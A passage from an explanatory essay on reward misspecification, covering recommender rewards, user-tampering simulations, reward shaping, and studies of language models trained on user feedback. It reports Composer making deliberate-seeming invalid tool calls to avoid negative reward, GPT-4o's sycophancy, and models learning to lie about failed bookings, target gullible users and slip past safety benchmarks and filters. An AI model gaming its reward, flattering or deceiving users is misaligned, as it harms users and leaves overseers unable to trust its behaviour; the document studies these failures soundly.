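Survey answers were too scarce to use directly. The platform could not ask about every item, and only about 2 per cent of surveys received a response, so it had one answer for every few thousand interactions. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore trained a second network output to predict whether a user would find an item satisfying, meaning worth four or five stars. Most answers were favourable, perhaps because people prefer to answer about things they liked, so a model could do well by predicting satisfaction every time. To prevent this, the researchers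 gave unfavourable answers three to five times as much weight in training and then recalibrated the predictions to match the true proportions.

The new reward multiplies engagement by predicted satisfaction. If the predictions are right, the honest title in the tennis example earns 50 × 0.8, or 40, and the misleading one earns 120 × 0.2, or 24, which reverses the ranking by clicks. In the live system, this multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase the satisfying kind. Setting the reward to zero when predicted satisfaction fell below 0.75 worked better. In the example, that increases the honest title's lead from 16 to 40, which trains the policy more strongly to choose it.

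The researchers randomly assigned users to the new reward or one based only on engagement, and compared the two for over a month. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23 per cent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 per cent. Both figures depend on a predictor of satisfaction, but not the one used in the reward. Users' survey answers also improved, with 0.48 per cent more five-star ratings and 1.89 per cent fewer ratings of one or two stars. Likes rose by 0.53 per cent, while dislikes fell by 1.11 per cent and dismissals by 3.03 per cent.

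The likes, dislikes and dismissals are the most persuasive part of this evidence because the reward's satisfaction predictor did not use them. If the policy had only found items whose satisfaction the predictor overestimated, dismissals probably would not have fallen. The effects are small, but the experiment changed only one of several nominators, and a separate ranker still decided what users saw.

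A predicted rating is the output of a reward model, so a policy can still over-optimise it. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training and compares them with the predictions. This can show where the predictions are too high if the answers cover the items that the new policy favours.

Even accurate satisfaction ratings would leave out part of what the company wants. Goodrow's example is a viewer who reports being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube handles such cases separately. Human evaluators judge a sample of videos, a model extends their judgements to the rest, and the recommender demotes whatever the model classes as borderline. After this began in 2019, watch time in the United States on borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to fell by 70 per cent.

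### What Kuaishou and Netflix reward now

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose apps have about 400 million daily users, generates recommendations with a system called OneRec. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The first version learned by reinforcement learning from a reward model that merged several objectives into one score. In *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the company's OneRec team warns that a policy can exploit quirks of such a model without any real improvement for users, but does not report a measured case.

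The second version can learn from users' recorded behaviour instead, and it corrects for the advantage that watch time gives to long videos. The system groups videos by length and calculates, for each new video, the percentage of earlier videos in the same group that the same person played for no longer than the new one. The groups cover wider ranges as videos get longer. If each group covers a doubling of length, for instance, the system compares a five-minute video with others of roughly four to eight and a half minutes. Videos whose percentages are in the top quarter of a training batch count as +1, any video that the user marks as disliked counts as −1, and the system ignores the rest.

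Under this rule, six minutes of a padded 20-minute video may be a poor result for someone who usually watches long videos to the end, while four minutes of a five-minute video may be a good one. The rule would then rank the tennis videos correctly, which raw watch time did not. But a video that someone watches to the end and regrets watching still counts as +1 unless they press "dislike".

The OneRec team argues that rewards based on users' behaviour avoid reward hacking. That is too strong. They remove the errors of a learned reward model, but playing time is itself a proxy, and the history of watch time at YouTube shows how it can mislead. The team's own live tests suggest that each reward mainly raised what it counted. The following changes on the main Kuaishou app are relative to the first version of OneRec:

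| Measure | Learning from the reward model | Learning from playing time and dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% |
| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% |
| Forwards | +12.02% | +0.80% |

Interactions grew far more with the reward model, which took several objectives into account. The pattern differed on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, where the reward model also produced the larger gain in watch time. The figures cannot show whether the extra comments came from better videos or from videos that provoke people to comment.

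In another of the team's experiments, the policy was rewarded for playing time and trained only on recommendations made by the older system. Watch time on the main app rose by 1.05 per cent, but comments and forwards, which earned no reward, fell by 4.98 per cent and 2.16 per cent. This resembles the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which optimisation reduces whatever earns no reward. Yet when the training data also included OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 6.39 per cent and forwards by 3.43 per cent under the same reward, while the gain in watch time shrank to 0.65 per cent. The losses therefore depended as much on the training data as on the reward.

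Kuaishou's push notifications are closer to the original clickbait problem, since a notification has to win a click before it can do anything else. Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *HGenPush*, state that training on clicks alone leads to clickbait recommendations, though they do not measure how much. Their system still learns from clicks, and adds a reinforcement-learning step that scores the videos a person watches in the session after clicking:

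| What the user does | Points |
|---|---|
| Plays the video properly, visits its author's profile or lingers over the comments | +2 |
| Likes, shares or comments on the video, or follows its author | +1 |
| Leaves after a short play | −2 |
| Marks the video as disliked | −5 |
| Reports the video | −10 |

The system adds up the points, so a video that someone plays properly and likes earns 3. It then subtracts the session's average and divides by its standard deviation. In a session with scores of 3, 2, −2 and −7, the average is −1, so the first video ends up at about +1.0 and the last at about −1.5. In a session where every video disappoints, this method can reinforce bad recommendations. With scores of −2, −2 and −7, the two videos that the user abandoned are above average, so training makes them more likely.

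In a live test, the added step raised the rate of forwarding by 7.57 per cent, complete plays by 0.90 per cent and likes by 0.75 per cent compared with training on clicks alone. The click-through rate was 1.00 per cent above the existing system's before the step was added and 1.08 per cent above it afterwards. Most of the improved measures are close to actions that earn points, so they show that the policy learned its reward. A survey, or a count of misleading notifications before and after the change, would be better evidence that clickbait declined.

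Liang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, giving training examples more weight the longer people watched. The system's success at predicting the right video among its first 100 suggestions fell from 39.6 to 33.9 per cent. With the reinforcement-learning step, it was almost unchanged at 39.4 per cent.

Netflix's GenRec is a language model that takes a member's viewing history as text and ranks the whole catalogue. In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) state the objective as members' long-term benefit rather than short-term engagement, and they treat that benefit as a proxy for satisfaction and retention. Netflix counts long plays and strong explicit feedback as positive examples, with thresholds that depend on the type of content, and leaves out most very short plays and stray clicks from the viewing history.

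GenRec uses rewards without full reinforcement learning. It learns to predict what members choose next, and the rewards determine how much each past choice counts. If each choice is weighted by the reward that followed it, the method has the same form as the YouTube update without its correction for past frequency, so the model would tend to stay closer to what earlier recommenders showed. This loses some reward when the reward is well specified, but it can limit the damage when it isn't. In the tennis example, the uncorrected learner chose the misleading title 21 per cent of the time, while the corrected one always chose it.

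In a large live test, GenRec achieved statistically significant gains over Netflix's existing ranker. The test replaced the whole model, so it does not show how much of the gains came from the rewards.

### Do people want what engagement selects?

The company experiments mostly compare one reward with another, using the company's own measures. Outside researchers have instead compared a ranked feed with an unranked one and asked users what they think of the posts.

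In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared posts in Twitter users' ranked timelines with those the same users would have seen in reverse chronological order. In February 2023, they collected both sets of posts for 806 users and asked them to rate posts from each. Among political posts, 62 per cent in the ranked timeline expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological one, and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38 per cent.

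Users in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility, though it also tended to favour posts from their own political side. The audit therefore supports a limited version of the clickbait argument, since engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics. In the code that Twitter released in March 2023, a network predicts several kinds of engagement and a formula combines the predictions with fixed weights, so the ranker was not a reinforcement learner.

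Later experiments changed what people saw and measured the effect on their attitudes. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Showing less content that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes warmed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing more cooled them by about the same amount. The selection of posts can therefore affect attitudes, but the experiment does not show that an engagement reward caused the selection, because the researchers chose which content to move.

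Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving users from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and shifted some political opinions in a conservative direction, while the opposite move had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected hostility between partisans.

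Other large experiments have found little effect on attitudes. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election. A randomly chosen group got a chronological feed, and the others kept the usual ranked one. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but was not significantly more or less polarised than the others. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied the recommendations on a purpose-built imitation of YouTube for nearly 9,000 participants and found limited effects on their opinions.

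These results are compatible with the Twitter audit, because a feed can show people posts they would rather not see without changing their politics. Polarisation is a poor measure of clickbait's effects, because its most direct harms are wasted time and disappointment. The experiments also provide little evidence about how creators adapt to a reward, because each changed what a limited number of people saw while creators kept publishing for everyone else.

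YouTube's figures also cast doubt on whether sensational material increases engagement at all. Goodrow wrote that when the company demoted salacious and tabloid-type videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. He added that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying that the Earth is round. He did not publish the design of the comparison or its margin of error, and the company had itself found watch time to be an inadequate proxy.

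If the figure is right, the earlier recommender had been promoting videos that, over months, reduced even its own measure. Perhaps a sensational video holds people's attention today but makes them a little less likely to come back. A predictor of the next click would miss this effect, and so would an agent like Chen and colleagues' nominator, which counts rewards over 4 to 10 hours. A longer horizon could capture it, but would also give the agent more time to increase its reward by changing what people want.

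## What does an agent learn when people's reactions are its reward?

A person who clicks, rates or complains is part of the environment the agent acts on, as the targets in the lagoon were for the boat. An agent rewarded for delayed effects can therefore get more reward by changing how the person will react later. A one-step predictor is trained only on the next reaction, so it gets no reward for doing this.

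Suppose a recommender shows a viewer two videos in turn and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The viewer clicks on gardening videos 50 per cent of the time and on angry political commentary 30 per cent of the time. Once the viewer has seen one piece of commentary in the feed, clicked or not, the chance of a click on commentary rises to 80 per cent.

| Plan | Expected clicks, first video | Expected clicks, second video | Total |
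|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gardening, then commentary | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Commentary twice | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A one-step predictor chooses gardening both times, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. An agent that maximises total clicks accepts fewer on the first video to get more on the second. With a discount factor γ, commentary is the better choice if 0.3 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, if γ is above two thirds. The advantage of commentary grows with the length of the session, and over ten videos without discounting it gets 7.5 expected clicks, compared with 5 for gardening.

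The calculation would be the same if the viewer had acquired a taste for opera. A reward based only on clicks doesn't distinguish a change the viewer welcomes from one the viewer would regret.

A one-step predictor can still change people by accident. If it happens to show this viewer some commentary, the click rate jumps to 80 per cent, and after retraining the predictor will recommend more commentary. But it has no incentive to give up clicks now to cause that jump.

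### Recommenders that change simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to raise their long-term engagement. Under their counterfactual test, a policy exploits this opportunity if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. The planner in the example meets this test because it would have chosen gardening in such a world.

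Despite the name, Kasirzadeh and Evans do not classify user tampering as reward tampering. The reward for a click stays at 1, and the agent changes only how the user responds, which is part of the environment. Most proposed solutions to reward tampering therefore do not apply. One that might is to reward the agent for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original tastes. But someone who became interested in politics independently of the recommendations would then keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

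In their simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 articles in turn, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. The researchers programmed one effect, loosely based on experiments with social media users: an article from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action.

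With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leanings. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles for the next quarter and mainly left-wing ones for the remaining half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist user articles they already liked. The same pattern appeared with users who were not in its training.

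The order makes sense because the recommender gives up clicks early to gain more later. Showing a right-wing article to the strong left user loses 0.3 of an expected click. If that raised the user's left-wing click rate by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.44, the recommender would need to show eight more left-wing articles to make up the loss, so provoking the user can increase total clicks only early in the session.

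The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use such an effect where one exists, but the researchers built the effect into the simulation. They also tested a simpler recommender that picked the first ten articles at random and then used only the source with the most clicks on average. It earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy even though a safer one earned almost as much. The small difference also suggests that a platform with users like the simulated ones would give up little reward by preventing the manipulation.

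Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect shifts in users' preferences before a recommender is released. Using logs of what users saw and chose, they trained a model to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender not yet deployed. They valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their preferences at the start, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

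| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31 per cent over the one-step recommender, but it did so by shifting people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The items they ended up choosing had no value by their original preferences. The one-step recommender also shifted preferences in the same direction, but less.

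For the policy in the last row, Carroll and colleagues added the other two measures to the reward, so it scored highly on them partly because it was trained to. Its engagement was 30 per cent lower than the unpenalised learner's, a loss they describe as slight. It was about 8 per cent lower than that of the one-step recommender, which is closer to what many platforms use.

This too was a simulation, and the researchers built it so that a reinforcement learner would earn more reward by shifting preferences. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The experiments on live feeds at Facebook, Instagram and X come closest to measuring it. They show that ranking can change some attitudes but not others, but they don't show whether any recommender had learned to change attitudes because this raised its reward. A direct test would randomly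 assign users to recommenders with the same reward but different planning horizons, later give everyone the same feed, and check whether the groups' interests still differed.

### Cursor's live training

Two developers of language models have described what happened when users' live reactions supplied part of the reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, March 2026) explains how the company trains Composer, the coding model in its editor, on its interactions with users.

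In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, from users' work with the current version. It converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs a set of tests to check that the new version is not worse. If the version passes, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed also means that all or nearly all the training data come from the version being trained. According to Jackson and colleagues, older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

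In a controlled comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response delay fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error, and the first two measures closely resemble the user reactions it trains the model on.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative reward.

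Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate, but the discard rule could produce them without any plan. Discarding an example neither encourages nor discourages the behaviour in it. On hard tasks, genuine attempts mostly failed, and each failure made such attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so broken calls gained some of the probability that genuine attempts lost. On easy tasks, successful attempts earned reward and became more likely, which made broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

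A subtler problem came from the part of the reward that depends on edits. Composer received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. If a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, for example, asking is the better choice whenever an edit has less than an even chance of success, however clear the request. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, but under its reward function the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula.

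### Which hacks would users miss?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want.

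Cursor's cases lend the argument little support. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring rather than complaints with revealing the decline in editing, and they do not explain how they found the broken calls. Those calls may well have annoyed users, but the annoyance could not affect the reward while the company was discarding the examples. A second measure, the rate of editing, helped with the clarifying questions, and Cursor could have tracked it in a simulation too.

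Users can only object to what they notice. A programmer soon notices when a program won't run, but may accept one that has a security hole or handles only the tested cases. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that surfaces a month later, when a colleague may have to deal with it, comes too late to affect that feedback. People also seldom complain about a fault they enjoy, such as praise for a poor design.

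*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators to test models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general method behind InstructGPT. The training raised people's approval of the answers without necessarily making the answers more correct. When evaluators judged programs, their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent after the training, and they more often accepted wrong answers as right. A model trained on a different reward misled them far less often when it was wrong, which suggested to the researchers that flaws in the original reward caused the problem.

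Unlike evaluators in a study, Cursor's users have to keep working with the code they approve, and an edit that stays in a codebase is better evidence of quality than immediate approval. Cursor's claim is therefore plausible for failures that stop people working, but much weaker for hidden defects and flattery.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model prone to flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI.

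OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once and gives each a weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

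A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings are added at a quarter of the main signal's weight, the honest answer still scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.825. A second change that favours flattery equally has the same effect as raising that weight to a half, and the flattering answer then scores higher, at 1.05 to 1.00. Tests of each change alone would have missed the problem because the honest answer would still have scored higher.

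OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it largely measured how well people reacted to a model that OpenAI had trained partly on people's reactions. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

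By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could clearly see the fault. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to run an early trial with volunteers.

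The episode is good evidence that including user reactions in a reward can contribute to a fault in a widely used product. The evidence that the ratings in particular contributed is weaker, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without them. The episode also gives Cursor's argument some support, since wide use exposed the fault within days. But users had liked the same model in the A/B test, perhaps because a single agreeable answer is pleasant and the pattern becomes noticeable only over many answers.

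How strongly people favour agreeable answers varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Where the margin was large, agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. But for mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

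These results better fit OpenAI's account, in which a modest preference for flattery was enough to change the model's behavior, and count against the simpler explanation that people always reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models with a description of the user directly before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. OpenAI had found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

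Ratings from a live service point to a more serious problem than agreeableness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and flagged conversations with the potential to disempower users in ways they would regret. These were relatively rare, but those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings at above the usual rate. According to the paper, some people may simply want to defer. A model trained to collect thumbs-up ratings would still have an incentive to produce more of these conversations.

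### Manipulating only the users who can be influenced

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on ratings from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model held conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated them. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

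| Situation | What the simulated user rated well | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as to use drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | The conversation after a good first experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
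| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours emerged within a few rounds, although the model had almost always behaved well in most situations beforehand. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

The therapy and political conversations lasted a single step, so the model could not gain by influencing later reactions. Instead, it exploited what users already wanted to hear. Shortening an agent's horizon removes the incentive to change people, but it does not protect them from this kind of exploitation. The advice situation is closer to the two-step example, because the model's first answer affected what the user did, and the outcome affected the next rating. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

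In a follow-up experiment in the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to behave harmfully with them and properly with everyone else, even when the descriptions did not state that the users were gullible.

Even a small group of gameable users matters because a model can raise its average reward by targeting them. Suppose a harmful answer raises a gameable user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. Giving it to everybody would lower the average rating by 0.96, so a model that could not tell users apart would learn to avoid it. Giving it only to the gameable 2 per cent would raise the average by 0.02. Training rewards that gain, and an A/B test that reports average ratings would show a slight improvement.

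Standard safety tests also missed the harm. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2 per cent of users were gameable, there was no difference. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. However, the added examples improved the benchmark scores, which would make a harmful model look safer.

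The researchers had more success when another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, but the results were uneven. In the booking task, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. The filter was less likely to catch this behavior.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, but caution that the scratchpad text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. If it does not, reading the scratchpad would be an unreliable way to detect the manipulation.

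No real people took part, and the researchers accept that some of the feedback was unrealistic, especially in the advice setting. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, and the Claude.ai ratings make that more plausible. It is still unknown how often a commercial model would learn to target that minority, because its reward normally includes other signals that penalise such answers.

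*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later extended the simulations from individual users to audiences, training language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. In the elections, vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. These are relative increases, so the largest may partly reflect a low starting rate. The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

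## How do agents cut corners when they are paid for speed or progress?

Designers can measure speed far more accurately than they can measure a user's satisfaction. A reward for speed can still be misspecified, because a fast result is seldom all that they want. They usually subtract penalties for whatever the speed might damage, so the reward for one time step has the form

$$r = v - w_1 c_1 - w_2 c_2 - \dots$$

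Here *v* is the speed, each *c* measures something undesirable, such as crashes or time spent off the road, and each weight *w* sets how much extra speed would offset one unit of it. Anything the formula omits carries no penalty, which is how a simulated traffic controller rewarded for average speed came to block merging cars.

### The price of a crash

Suppose a car earns one point per metre, loses 1,000 points for a crash and then carries on. A risky manoeuvre gains it *g* metres and has a probability *p* of causing a crash. With a crash penalty of *w*, the manoeuvre pays if

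$$g > p\,w, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < g/w$$

If an agent earns one point per metre and loses 1,000 points for a crash, a risky move that gains five metres raises its expected reward as long as the added chance of a crash is below 0.5 per cent. Whoever set the penalty at 1,000 has therefore accepted one crash in 200 attempts to gain five metres, probably without noticing. Researchers who audit driving rewards calculate these thresholds to see whether anyone would defend them.

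If a crash ends the episode, the car also loses everything it would have earned afterwards. At 20 metres per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is 20/(1 − 0.99), or 2,000 points. The threshold for the same manoeuvre falls to 5/3,000, or about 0.17 per cent. Even with no crash penalty, it would be 5/2,000, or 0.25 per cent.

Small risks add up over a journey. If the car has 100 chances to gain five metres, each with a 0.1 per cent risk of a crash, the reward favours taking them all. Doing so gives the car about a 9.5 per cent chance of crashing at least once.

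A higher crash penalty makes the car drive more carefully, but if the penalty is too high, the best policy is to stay parked. Suppose that even careful driving carries a crash risk of one in 10,000 per step and earns 20 points per step. Once the penalty exceeds 200,000 points, the expected loss from driving is larger than the gain.

Designers can also encourage speed by subtracting points for every time step until the agent finishes. Staying in the episode longer then lowers the agent's total reward. Suppose the goal is 200 steps away, each step loses one point, and a crash loses 50 points and ends the episode. The agent loses 200 points if it drives to the goal but only 60 if it crashes after ten steps. Without discounting, the crash penalty would have to exceed 190 to make driving to the goal the better option. With a discount factor of 0.99, even an endless series of step penalties adds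 up to only 100, so any crash penalty above 100 would be enough.

A bonus at the goal can also fix the incentive, but an untrained agent may crash thousands of times before it first reaches the goal, and by then it has learned that crashing early brings only a small penalty. A reward for speed creates the opposite problem in tasks that are supposed to end, because the agent stops receiving reward when it arrives.

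### The bicycle that rode in circles

Rewards for progress towards a goal seem safer because they refer to the task itself. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent in a research simulation to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998) explains in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article on the balancing task, that the agent could turn the handlebars and lean, and that it received a penalty only when it fell. It needed about 500 falls to learn to balance.

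The researchers first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

An example with invented numbers shows why riding in circles was rewarded. Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. It rides around a circle with a radius of 30 metres, whose centre is 1,000 metres from the goal. On each lap it gets 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away, so it earns 60 points. After 18 laps it has 1,080 points, more than it could get by riding straight to the goal. Subtracting a point for every metre it moves away would reduce the total for each lap to zero.

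### Progress rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. For a move from *s* to *s*′, the agent receives its original reward plus a shaping reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

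Adding up these shaping rewards over *T* steps, with the usual discounting, gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the term for the last state shrinks towards zero as the episode continues. The shaping rewards then change the return by −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy gets the same adjustment, so the policy that was best before is still best.

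Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use a row of four positions followed by a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses one point for each move before the one that reaches the goal, and there is no discounting. One version adds three points for each step forward. Another assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal.

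| Moves | Original reward | Bonus for forward steps only | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One step forward and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the simple bonus, the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so it can eventually earn more than 106 without reaching the goal. With potentials, the shaping rewards for the loop are +3 and −3, which cancel, so the agent loses two points per loop, as it did originally.

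When γ is below 1, an agent can earn some shaping reward by going in a loop, but this reward gives it no reason to keep looping. If γ is 0.99 and the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres, a rider who stands still 1,000 metres away earns 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000, or 10 points, at every step. Over an endless episode, these points add up to 1,000 after discounting. A rider who reaches the goal, where the potential is zero, also earns a discounted total of 1,000 points of shaping reward, plus whatever the original reward gives for arriving.

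Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any added reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies. Potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking of all the other policies from a given starting point, so it falls under one of the two exceptions to the hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

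The guarantee does not correct flaws in the original reward. If that reward is the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon remains the best policy whatever potential the designer adds.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent receiving these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates of future reward already include the potentials. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess about which states are valuable, which saves time if the guess is good but can mislead a half-trained agent for a long time if it is bad.

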